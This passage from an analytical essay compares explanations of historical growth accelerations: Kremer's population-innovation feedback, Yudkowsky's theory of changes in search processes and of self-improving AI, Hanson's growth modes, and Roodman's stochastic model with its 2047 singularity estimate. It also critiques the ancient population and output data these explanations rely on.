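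Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, adds rewards for inventors to the population loop. In his simulation, people produced 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BC. He attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, allowing for inventors who duplicate each other's work, and a factor of about 4 to earlier discoveries that made later ones easier. The remaining factor of 245 comes from inventors receiving a larger share of output, through patents, prizes and patrons.

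That last factor needs caution, because nobody has measured how much foragers or medieval farmers paid their inventors. Jones assumes that the share paid to inventors was 5% in the twentieth century, and for earlier periods he calculates the share that makes his simulated population match the historical estimates. The calculated shares therefore also include the effects of anything else that made people more inventive, such as the specialist networks that Hanson favours as an explanation.

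In the model in Jones's "Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?", with the values he chose, population growth eventually brings about something like an industrial revolution even if the rewards to inventors never improve. But if those rewards had stayed at their nineteenth-century level, the great rise in living standards would have come more than 300 years later. The feedback between population and ideas could therefore make a transition likely without determining its date.

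### A new loop in each era

The feedback may not have been the same throughout. In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer (2023) describe human history as a series of self-reinforcing loops, each built on earlier ones. Early humans burned woodland, which turned into grassland with more food, so the land supported more people, who lit more fires. Farming let people settle and raise larger families, who then relied more on farming. Much later, coal made production cheaper, and the profits paid for more mines, better machines and the transport to connect them.

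Their account of farming also explains why growth might be hard to reverse. A small group that tries farming can go back to foraging if the harvest is poor. Once its population exceeds what wild food can support, it has to keep farming. The threshold in this account is a particular population density, beyond which the feedback loop involves family size, land clearance and manure as well as the number of inventors.

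Foragers are hard to reconcile with the idea of one continuous loop. Lenton and Scheffer cite a comparison of many cultures that found no evidence of self-driven growth among foragers, whose numbers depended heavily on how much food the surrounding land produced. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technical progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed, but that alone is consistent with the loop, since Kremer would expect very little progress from a few million people.

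The evidence for farmers is better but still modest. In the same comparison, the gain of the loop between population and innovation is about 0.25. On the usual definition of gain, an initial increase of 100 people would lead to 25 more, then about six more, and so on, for a total of about 133. A loop of that strength amplifies other causes of growth but cannot sustain growth without them.

On whether the transitions share a cause, Lenton and Scheffer fall between Hanson and Kremer. In their view, all the transitions involve feedback, but different things feed back in each. This is plausible, though so far they have mostly diagrammed other people's hypotheses, and they say that testing and modelling will come later. Almost any lasting burst of growth involves some feedback, so the resemblance may be too general to explain why the speed-ups were similar in size.

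### Why the loop weakened when people got richer

Kremer's simple model assumes that population keeps up with technology instantly, but there is a limit to how fast people can have and raise children. As technology improved faster, population growth fell behind and incomes began to rise. Up to a certain income, richer people had more surviving children and the loop continued, but above that income they had fewer.

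Europe went through these stages in order. Total output in western Europe grew by about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820, and Galor and Weil calculate that population growth absorbed two-thirds of the increase in both periods. Between 1929 and 1990 it absorbed only a fifth. In England, yearly births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

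Economists give several reasons why income stopped raising fertility. When wages rise, especially women's wages, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Parents also spend more on each child's education, which makes a large family expensive. Galor and Weil think the main cause of this shift towards education was rapid technical change rather than high income. The fall from over six children per woman to under three took nearly a century in Britain, according to Lenton and Scheffer, but less than 25 years in many countries where it came later.

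After the demographic transition, extra output no longer led to extra people. More people still produced more ideas, but population growth no longer sped up as technology improved. In the general formula for invention, Kremer sets ψ to 6/5 and φ to 2/5, which makes population growth proportional to population as long as extra output turns into extra people. If population instead grows by a constant 1% a year regardless of income, the same values give steady technical progress of 2% a year. If population growth halves, technical progress eventually halves too.

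The feedback explanation accounts for the steady growth of the industrial era without a new way of inventing things, because the same process of invention produces accelerating growth before the demographic transition and steady growth after it. It does not explain steady growth under farming, when extra output still led to more people. If Hanson is right that the farming economy had a constant doubling time, something must have kept the feedback from accelerating growth.

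More education can make up for fewer people for a while, since a better-educated population contains more potential inventors. But people cannot keep adding years of schooling forever. The loop could regain its old strength only if extra output again produced extra inventors, either through higher birth rates or through something that can do inventors' work, such as AI.

### Whether the loop reaches back to animals

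Kremer starts his record a million years ago with *Homo erectus* because that species made tools. He points out that other animals' population growth normally slows as their numbers rise, since they compete for the same food. The same happens in his model when research productivity is set to zero, and the population stops growing once it fills its habitat.

Natural selection offers a partial parallel, because a larger population produces more mutations. But a useful mutation, unlike an idea, spreads only to descendants. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman suggests that early human techniques such as the handaxe may also have spread no faster than their inventors' descendants. For this reason, and because the older figures are conjectural, he prefers to begin his analysis in 10,000 BC.

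The growth of animal brains also lacks the second half of the loop. Better farming supports more farmers, but larger brains need more food and do not necessarily lead to a larger population. There is also no obvious reason why a bigger brain should make the next increase in brain size come sooner. Hanson estimates a constant doubling time for brain size, whereas feedback would have shortened it. More people finding more ideas may explain much of what happened after humans began to share what they learned, but it cannot explain how they became able to share it.

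## Yudkowsky's explanation: changes in the process that searches for better designs

In Kremer's model, a constant called g sets how productive each person is at research. The model doesn't explain where g comes from, or why it is close to zero for other animals. Yudkowsky's theory starts with these questions. He thinks the most fundamental changes in history came when a new way of finding good designs appeared, or when an existing way changed.

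### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky calls any process that searches for better designs optimization, meaning that it hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you rearranged a car's atoms at random, you would almost never get something that could carry you, let alone as well as the original car. The car's engineers found one of the rare arrangements that work. The less likely a design is to arise by chance, the more optimization it took to produce.

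One way to measure this is in bits, where each extra bit halves the size of the target. Random sampling would hit a forty-bit target about once in a trillion tries, but would probably never hit a thousand-bit target anywhere in the universe. Before life began, there was only random sampling. For example, a star that burned unusually long did not make later stars more like itself.

The first molecule that copied itself changed this. If chance alone gave a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of finding that molecule in a given place, ten billion copies would raise the probability to 10⁻²⁰. Yudkowsky thinks the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies. A few faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became common, and their own errors led to even better molecules.

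He illustrates this by imagining that someone replaces several tonnes of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of life falls almost to nothing, but life has advanced by billions of years of evolution, and the cells will soon multiply to replace the lost mass. Yudkowsky therefore considers the amount of living matter a poor measure of the search's progress. He later said much the same about population and economic output, the quantities Hanson measures.

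### The object level and the meta level

Yudkowsky separates the designs that improve, which he calls the object level, from the process that improves them, which he calls the meta level. Before humans, the object level included cats and butterflies, and the meta level was natural selection. A cat is much more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that produced it, but a better cat does not make natural selection work better. He describes the meta level as "protected" from the changes it produced.

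Designs can still improve at an accelerating rate when the search process stays the same, because one good design often makes others possible. Yudkowsky compares this to jumping between islands when good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper makes faster progress as the islands improve, without getting better at jumping.

Sex is his main example of a change to the meta level. It lets offspring inherit a different useful mutation from each parent, whereas without sex a single line of descent has to acquire both. Such changes are rare because one that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within the next few.

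Animal brains also search for solutions, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Human brains became a second major search process because people could design many kinds of things and pass their designs on for others to improve. Yudkowsky (2013) compares the speed of evolution and human design in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a restatement of his theory. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or roughly 19,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. This comparison overstates the programmer's advantage, since programmers rely on tools that other people spent decades building and many mutations can spread at once, but these adjustments are small compared with the gap.

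Once people became the main designers, the human brain became the protected part. Yudkowsky counts writing and science as changes to the meta level because they affect how people think and what they can preserve. He considers them shallow compared with the brain, whose basic structure has not changed since the first farmers. For example, whoever first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, could not rebuild their own brain to follow it.

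### Three quantities that set the speed of search

In a November 2008 chapter of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky breaks the speed of search into three parts. The first is how many nearby designs are improvements, and how large those improvements are. The second is the resources used for searching, such as the number of animals in a population or the amount of computing power. The third is efficiency, or how much searching the process does with those resources.

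| Change | What it mainly affected, on Yudkowsky's account |
|---|---|
| Cells | Nearby designs: chemicals inside a cell could specialize and share the benefits |
| DNA | Nearby designs, and how much information a lineage could preserve |
| Sex | Efficiency of natural selection |
| Bodies with many kinds of cell | Nearby designs |
| Farming | Resources at first; efficiency later, through specialists and writing |

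The categories overlap. Yudkowsky calls it a matter of taste whether cells changed the meta level. He suggested that DNA might count because it opened up so many new designs, then joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

Computer chess shows the difference between resources and efficiency. By Yudkowsky's figures, the computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion calculations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 500 points higher is expected to score about 95%, counting a draw as half a win, so the later program played much better with a fifth of the computing power.

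Extra resources may also bring much less than a proportional gain. Yudkowsky guesses that natural selection speeds up only with the logarithm of population, up to a limit, in which case going from a thousand animals to a million only doubles its speed. In Kremer's model, a thousandfold increase in people makes technology improve a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky does not apply the logarithm to people, but he doubts that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing. Kremer's estimates suggest a nearly proportional relationship, but they can't separate the effect of having more people from that of each person searching more efficiently. If population and efficiency rose together, a test that counts only people will overstate the effect of population.

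### What farming changed

Yudkowsky had not thought of farming as a major innovation when he first set out the theory in June 2008, and he added an explanation after Hanson raised it. His explanation was that people worked out that seeds grow into plants and told their children, which required only the brains and language they already had. Farming then supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, although poor nutrition may have made each of them slightly worse at thinking.

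Yudkowsky thinks the more important effects came later. Farmers eventually produced a surplus, which supported governments, cities and specialists. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he adds that settled farmers traded with the same people repeatedly, which led them to record debts and so to invent writing. He calls this kind of sequence a cascade. He also suspects that going from a hundred farmers who occasionally thought about a subject to one person who spent a lifetime on it was a bigger gain than going from one forager to those hundred farmers.

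The population record only partly fits Yudkowsky's explanation. In Kremer's estimates, most of the early speed-up in population growth came around 5000 BC, before anyone had writing and before specialists could have had much effect. Farming explains that speed-up better, and Yudkowsky treats farming as an ordinary object-level invention.

### Why a self-rewriting AI would be new

No search process in this history could thoroughly redesign itself. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to understand and rewrite its own program would be the first that could. The laws of physics would still limit it, and at first so would its hardware, but neither of those does the searching. He illustrates the difference with a wheelbarrow. If it is pushed at a constant speed, it covers the same distance every hour. If its speed were proportional to the distance already covered, that distance would grow exponentially.

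Hanson pointed out that the ability to rewrite a program is not enough, because a system may not know which changes would help. Yudkowsky accepts this for weak systems, and compares such an AI to a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain. He expects a threshold below which improvements run out and above which each one helps the AI find enough others to keep going.

He illustrates this with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more, one neutron produces a chain of about 1,700 before the reaction dies out. At an average of 1.0006, which Fermi's team reached, the reaction keeps growing.

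The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. When k is 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds. In Fermi's pile this took two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the reaction hadn't needed those delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI that improves by editing its own program could likewise get its returns much sooner than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

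Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that Fermi had a precise theory of neutrons and had calculated when the reaction would start. Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of intelligence. He acknowledged that an AI's growth would be less regular than a chain reaction, because the AI has to find a new improvement each time. The nuclear example therefore shows that a small change in k can have an enormous effect, but it gives no reason to think that k for an AI would be above one.

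### Steady selection and the evolution of humans

Yudkowsky bases his argument that k could be above one on human evolution. The opposing view is that each improvement to a mind takes far more effort than the last. Suppose an AI that spends w units of effort gains only the natural logarithm of w. Spending 1,000 units gives it 6.9 more. If it then spends all 1,006.9, it gains about 6.9 again. Reinvesting the first gain has added less than a hundredth of a unit, so under this assumption self-improvement soon becomes pointless.

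Yudkowsky replies that natural selection worked on our ancestors at a roughly constant rate, yet they did not need exponentially more time for each advance in intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He thinks this is because our ancestors entered a cascade, in which a better understanding of other people led to a better understanding of oneself, then to language and politics, though he presents this order as a guess.

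The argument depends on treating those two steps as similar in size, and species names are a poor measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges the objection that *Homo erectus* may stand out because it lived long enough ago to get its own name. Using time to measure effort is also a problem, because in his own story politics increased the selection pressure for outwitting rivals. If natural selection favoured intelligence more strongly in later periods, time understates the selective effort behind the later steps.

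Modern science is a less encouraging case. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that the average researcher contributes less as the profession expands, but he also mentions that the remaining problems may be harder. If they are, people need exponentially more effort just to maintain steady progress, and an AI would face the same problems. Human evolution is evidence that improvements do not always become so much harder to find, but an AI searching for ways to improve itself could resemble either case.

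### Hanson's test against the historical record

Hanson reasoned that if changes to the search process matter most, the largest speed-ups in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, which were entirely new processes. Changes within a process, such as sex, writing and science, should have brought the next largest, followed by ordinary inventions. The arrival of human culture should then have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. But by Hanson's estimates, all three transitions were of similar size.

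He also thought the theory was wrong about the causes. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful on its own. He found it more plausible that farming began once people had gained enough skill with plants and animals to live in one place.

The fossil record gave the theory little support either. Hanson listed five dramatic events from one account of that record:

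- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
- thread-like bacteria, 3.5 billion
- single-celled organisms with complex cells, 1.8 billion
- sexual reproduction in such organisms, 1.1 billion
- animals with many cells, 0.6 billion

Perhaps two of these changed how natural selection works. The first human culture, which should be one of the greatest breaks, is barely noticeable beside them. Hanson gave this comparison little weight because the fossil record is so incomplete.

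Hanson's comparison of the three later transitions also has a weakness. The speed-up for humans compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population, not how quickly genes and culture produced new designs, so it doesn't show whether culture was a much faster search process. The figures for farming and industry are better, but in Yudkowsky's theory neither was the arrival of a new process, and the theory gives no clear prediction of the relative size of their speed-ups. Hanson's test therefore counts against a simple ranking of innovations by how "meta" they are, but provides little evidence about whether human culture was a uniquely large break.

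### Whether growth measures the speed of search

Yudkowsky had not thought of deriving such a prediction, and he replied that population and output are poor measures of search. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more food. It may replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land will support about 9% fewer wolves. Natural selection has produced a better hunter even though the population has fallen. Similarly, better weapons can spread among people without increasing the food supply.

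Biologists have had similar trouble measuring progress. The evolutionary biologist George Williams, whose example appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, questioned whether growing complexity shows that evolution is advancing. The liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite, has a far more complex life cycle than a frog, passing through a series of forms in water, snails and sheep. To find out whether sex sped up evolution, Yudkowsky would measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change, and whether a species can maintain more complexity despite harmful mutations, but both are hard to determine from fossils.

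The reply works well for wolves but less well for farmers, because in a Malthusian economy long-run population growth measures how quickly people find and adopt better ways to produce food. It doesn't measure progress in weapons, art or mathematics, but it captures much of what early farmers were trying to improve. Population growth therefore gives some information about search, though Yudkowsky can fairly call it an incomplete measure.

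He also denied that his theory ranks innovations so simply. He argued that an object-level invention can have an enormous effect if it opens up many other designs. He thought little had changed at the meta level between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans. Hanson agreed that meta-level innovations may be larger on average, and that the number of new designs an innovation opens up also matters.

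This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If growth speeds up without a change at the meta level, Yudkowsky can say that people had reached an area where good designs were plentiful. If a change at the meta level has no visible effect, he can say that good designs were scarce or that the effect was slow to appear. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a later repost of one of Hanson's chapters, argues that writing's effect was delayed, because we should expect a longer delay the more indirectly a change affects growth.

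Such delays are real. If writing had raised an economy's growth from 0.08% to 0.12% a year, output would have been only 4% higher after a century than without it, and about 50% higher after a thousand years. Our estimates for early periods are too rough to show the change at first. But allowing a delay of thousands of years, as between writing and industry, creates the same problem as Hanson's thresholds, because almost any early invention could then be credited with a later jump in growth.

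Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change at the meta level to speed up growth if past changes had no clear connection with past speed-ups. He hoped Yudkowsky had other data to support his ideas if he could not connect them to history. Yudkowsky answered that he would need a close fit to the data to predict a doubling time, but much less evidence to judge whether an AI that improves itself would develop gradually. Hanson's request for data is reasonable even for that broader judgement, because the answer depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Yudkowsky's theory does not specify.

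### The 2013 restatement

Yudkowsky later moved some way towards Hanson's position on evidence. He still saw intelligence as efficient optimization across many kinds of problem, but conceded that how small a target a search hits does not correspond directly to most of what we can observe in history. He suggested that it may be better to study this question through forms of growth that we can measure. He asked how much further improvement a mind gets from investing its improvements in itself, and admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

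He also treats Hanson's growth modes as just one item in a list of facts that any good theory should fit, along with chess ratings, computer chips and human evolution. He sees no reason for all of these to follow one law of growth. He thinks a graph of how much complex order Earth produced per unit of time would have two sudden breaks, at the beginning of life and at the arrival of human intelligence. In 2008 he had already said that farming set "too low a standard" to belong in a list with animal and human brains.

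On this view, farming and industry do not especially resemble the arrival of human intelligence, so no shared cause explains why Hanson's speed-ups are alike. The similarity would have to come from chance or from how Hanson measured growth, though Yudkowsky does not show that it did. He proposes that each side write down exactly how returns to intelligence depend on effort and state which observations would rule its version out. He leaves this as an open problem. A solution would have to account for the speed-ups that came with farming and industry as well as for the evolution of the brain.

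## The case for separate causes, and whether the data show similar jumps

Each acceleration may have had its own cause, with no shared explanation to find, and the four may look alike only because Hanson put them in one list after the fact. This view doesn't have to propose a mechanism, so it is the natural default if the jumps resemble each other only weakly. The case for it therefore depends on how good the evidence for that resemblance is.

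### How surprising the resemblance is

Hanson's three speed-ups multiplied the growth rate by about 150, 250 and 60. Suppose unrelated causes could have multiplied it by anything from 3 to 10,000, with a speed-up between 10 and 100 as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. Three speed-ups picked at random would then fall within a factor of about four of one another 8% of the time, and two would do so 32% of the time. If the possible range is only 10 to 1,000, the chances rise to 22% and 52%. Without the era of brain growth, only two speed-ups remain, and their similarity hardly needs explaining.

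The speed-up from brains to foragers is the most doubtful of the three because, as Hanson acknowledged, brain growth is not economic growth. He could have used two other fossil trends: the mass of the largest animal, which gives a speed-up of about 310, and brain size relative to body size, which gives about 220. Either would have looked just as similar to the later jumps, so the resemblance does not depend on which of the three trends he chose. But all three compare the size of an animal with the number of people, and nobody knows how to convert one kind of doubling into the other.

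The figure for industry has a milder version of the same problem, because it includes rising wealth as well as population. Hanson had a good reason to count wealth, but the jump looks much smaller without it. World population now grows by about 1% a year, so it doubles in about 70 years, only 13 times faster than the farming economy did.

The list of events also depends on who compiles it. Roodman recounts that in 1947 François Meyer argued that human development had accelerated in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Only the first and last are close to Hanson's dates. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry counts seven major transitions in the history of life, ending with language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, in the middle of Hanson's forager mode. Hanson can reply that he got his dates for farming and industry by fitting curves to the whole record, which is a fair answer if the record is accurate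 enough and the curves are the right ones.

### Different kinds of growth in different eras

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, gives the most developed argument that growth worked differently in different eras. He focuses mainly on industry and leans towards what he calls a phase transition. On this view, some barrier to growth fell during the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, or some new feedback loop began, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one.

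Garfinkel thinks the causes of growth changed from era to era. Human evolution and changes in climate may explain most of the rises and falls in forager numbers. Farmers grew more numerous by clearing land, spreading better crops and acquiring draft animals. Industrial economies rely much more on research, and on energy from sources other than plants and muscles. He finds it suspicious that Kremer's model reduces all this to the number of people having ideas.

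Modern countries show that something other than scale can hold growth back. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, although the two countries were alike in many other ways. Garfinkel attributes the gap to institutions. If every country before 1700 faced barriers that only some faced afterwards, growth could have jumped without a sudden rise in the number of inventors.

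Roodman replied that economists use "technology" for anything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, so Kremer's model already covers institutions and culture. A larger population also tries out more ways of organizing itself, and others can copy the ones that work. But this defense makes the equation vaguer. If technology includes property law and attitudes to commerce, we can no longer assume the disputed claim that it grows with the number of people thinking about it.

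The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Garfinkel's article. Garfinkel had listed seven ways in which farming economies differ from industrial ones, including energy, transport, education and finance. Christiano argued that if seven unrelated things drive growth, they will change at different times, so growth will rise gradually rather than suddenly unless something makes them change together. Garfinkel answered that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that historians trace causal links between several of them, though he never finds these accounts quite satisfying.

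Christiano is right that a longer list of causes makes a sudden break harder to explain, but his objection applies to the causes of a single transition. Farming and industry could each have had one main cause, and those two causes could be unrelated.

Even steady growth within an era does not need a single cause. The economic historian Anton Howes commented that every invention or reform brings only a finite gain. The first farmers to buy tractors benefit most, later buyers benefit less, and the gain ends once every farm has one. Apparently steady growth is a long series of such gains, and growth speeds up when they come closer together. This account fits separate causes well but does not explain why the gains came so much closer together after 1700.

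### What the ancient figures are made of

All these arguments depend on how fast populations grew long before anyone counted them. DeLong estimated early world product by multiplying population by income per person, and he estimated income from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, an extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and DeLong applied the same relationship to earlier periods. Early farming populations grew by a few hundredths of 1% a year, which adds only about $50 to his estimate of income per person. His estimates of ancient incomes are therefore nearly constant, and his world product rises and falls with population, so it can't be used as an independent check on the population estimates.

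Roodman objects that DeLong measured this relationship over a period when the Malthusian economy was breaking down, then applied it to the earlier period when that economy was intact. DeLong's results also disagree with later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison estimated that income fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rose by a quarter by 1500, while DeLong's method gives a rise of about a fifth in the first period and very little in the second.

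DeLong also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this adjustment out of his figures because goods had improved before 1800 too. Hanson used the series DeLong preferred, which appears to include it. Without the adjustment, an industrial doubling time of 15 years would become nearly 18.

Roodman's series also relies on assumptions. He assumes everyone in 10,000 BC had an income of $400 a year, and he fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His figure for income per person therefore drops between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

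The population estimates are no more reliable. Published figures for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC through 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. HYDE, a database climate researchers use, gives margins of error of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

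For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson rejected Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates as forty-year-old speculations. He replaced them with two newer figures, about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and about 500,000 around 750,000 BC. The first is a genetic estimate of the breeding population from which living people descend, and many others may have been alive at the time. If one tribe wipes out another and then multiplies, the genetic measure can fall while the real population rises.

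The second figure comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss and seems to result from an arithmetic mistake. Weiss assumed that people occupied 34.5 million square kilometres at a density of 0.28 per square kilometre. That makes 9.65 million people, about 19 times the half million he reported. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper was wrong.

This matters a great deal for the forager mode. With the half million, the population doubles every 220,000 years up to 750,000 BC and every 250,000 years after that, which looks like steady growth. With 9.65 million, the population would have to fall by more than half before farming began. In Deevey's figures, the population doubles every 230,000 years between 1 million BC and 300,000 BC, and every 160,000 years from then until 25,000 BC, so growth speeds up within the forager era, as the feedback explanation predicts.

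Hanson estimates that the farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the foraging economy. Deevey's figures give a similar speed-up of about 220 times, with an average doubling time of about 200,000 years for foragers. But there is almost no evidence that foragers grew at a steady rate, which is what makes their era a separate growth mode.

### Hanson's curves

Hanson's record contains 54 estimates of world product. He first fitted it with the sum of four exponential curves. He then fitted three exponential curves joined by his formula for sharp or gradual transitions, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The value of a was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry.

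When x and y are equal, total output is 2^(1/a) times either of them, which is about 1.3 times for farming but about 1,600 times for industry. The two parts in the industrial transition therefore cannot be sectors whose output anyone could measure and add up. They are better understood as a way of describing how gradually the growth rate changed.

| | Sum of four exponentials | Three exponentials joined by the formula | Hyperbola |
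|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years | Shrink continuously |
| Speed-ups | 270, 15 and 4 times | 250 and 140 times | No separate jumps |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Adjustable numbers | 8 | 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, predicted from data up to 1900 (actual: 37 times) | 35 times | 22 times | Not reported |

The first two models fit the data almost equally well, but only one of them has jumps of similar size. In the sum of four exponentials, a mode with a doubling time of 58 years dominates from 1730 to 1903, and growth speeds up by factors of 270, 15 and 4. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for this extra mode. He thought it appeared only because a simple sum cannot produce a gradual transition, so he preferred the other model, which can. His reason is sensible, but the data do little to support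 the choice, since the model he preferred reduces the total squared error by only 8.5%. Someone who believed in a distinct early phase of industry could use the sum of exponentials and conclude that the jumps differed greatly in size.

The hyperbola fits much worse, and it reaches infinity in 2004. But it has only two or three adjustable numbers, and a curve with eight will nearly always fit more closely. The hyperbola Hanson used also doesn't account for chance events, so plagues and wars worsen its fit. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* takes DeLong's series, without the adjustment for better goods, as evidence that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. The same estimates can therefore look like steps or like a smooth acceleration.

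Hanson also tested his models by refitting them to only the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. It got the industrial doubling time almost right, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but put the changeover in about 2060 instead of 2020.

The simpler sum did well on this test, but growth had been speeding up for more than a century by 1900. The test therefore shows that the models could project an acceleration already under way. To show that they can predict a new mode, Hanson would have had to stop the data before 1700, when the industrial mode would have been too small to detect.

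The sum of exponentials also doesn't explain how a new mode begins. Roodman points out that, taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every later revolution already existed 2 million years ago. Suppose the industrial part of the economy doubled every 15 years and equalled the output of a billion people in 1903. It would then have equalled a single person's output in about 1450. Before then the curve corresponds to nothing real, so something outside the model must have started the mode.

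### Growth with random shocks

A smooth curve cannot show whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past or just an unusually lucky period. Roodman built a model that allows for luck. He reposted the paper in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and the data end in 2019. He starts with hyperbolic growth and adds two terms:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)dW

Y is world product. The first term represents the feedback loop, in which people reinvest part of their output. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The second term covers gradual losses, such as forgotten techniques, when δ is negative. The last adds a random shock at every moment, and σ sets its size. Roodman gave the shocks this form mainly because it lets him solve the equation exactly.

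A lucky century makes the economy larger, and because growth depends on size, the centuries that follow also grow faster. Kremer's statistical method treated each period's luck as separate and missed this effect. In Roodman's model, histories that begin at the same point can end up far apart. Garfinkel recalled that when Roodman ran the model repeatedly from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs.

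Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. When he scaled the ancient figures down or up in line with HYDE's margins of error, B moved only between 0.49 and 0.62.

The model follows the overall record well, with most actual figures since 10,000 BC falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But its errors come in runs, with world product increasingly far above the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and increasingly far below them since 1960. Independent shocks should not produce such a pattern. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the actual figure for 1820. One such result would be unremarkable, but the high figures that followed suggest that something had changed. Roodman accepts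 that growth may accelerate in episodes.

An exponent of 0.55 is also too low to produce Hanson's first jump. World product typically grew about 300-fold from the middle of one of his modes to the middle of the next. Ignoring losses and luck, that exponent would turn this growth into a rise of about 23-fold in the growth rate. Luck might explain the gap between that and the 60-fold speed-up of industry, but the speed-up for farming was more than ten times the predicted size. Either the forager estimates are badly wrong or farming sped up growth in other ways besides enlarging the population.

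Roodman formally tested his model against one in which growth had been constant throughout history, apart from random shocks, and decisively rejected constant growth. Hanson and Garfinkel also reject constant growth, so this result doesn't help decide between steps and smooth acceleration. Nobody has tested Hanson's modes in the same way, with shocks included.

### The year 2047

If B is above zero and nothing interferes, Roodman's equation leads to infinite output within a finite time. His preferred estimates put the median date at 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Because infinite output is physically impossible, he takes this result as a sign that the model leaves out something that will matter before then, such as natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy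 may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

The date depends on the assumed current growth rate, r, as well as on the exponent, B. In the simple hyperbolic equation, the time left before world product becomes infinite is 1/(B·r). World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, so r was a little under 4% a year. With B at 0.55, infinity would be about 50 years away, around 2069. For the date to be 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. The median comes so early because the fitted curve implies much faster growth than the recent rate.

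Other choices of data also change the date. Including estimates back to 1 million BC gives 2060 or 2041, depending on whether Roodman uses yearly or once-a-decade figures after 1950. With DeLong's series, which ends in 2000, the median year is 2022. In half of the simulations the date falls after the median, so an uneventful 2022 does not refute the model, but it is a reason to treat 2047 as a rough indication at best.

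### Whether growth was speeding up before 1700

Garfinkel argues that the period before the Industrial Revolution is what matters for explaining it. Everyone agrees that the growth rate rose sharply in the centuries around it, but if the feedback explanation is right, the rate should also have been rising for thousands of years before that.

Data from the whole of history cannot show this. Suppose an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. An equation in which growth depends on size would fit its history with an exponent above zero, even though the economy had only switched from one rate to another. The exponents that Kremer and Roodman found could partly reflect such a switch. Roodman replied that a wrong model should leave patterns in its errors, and that Kremer had checked for them. He is right in principle, but his own model leaves such patterns on either side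 of the industrial era.

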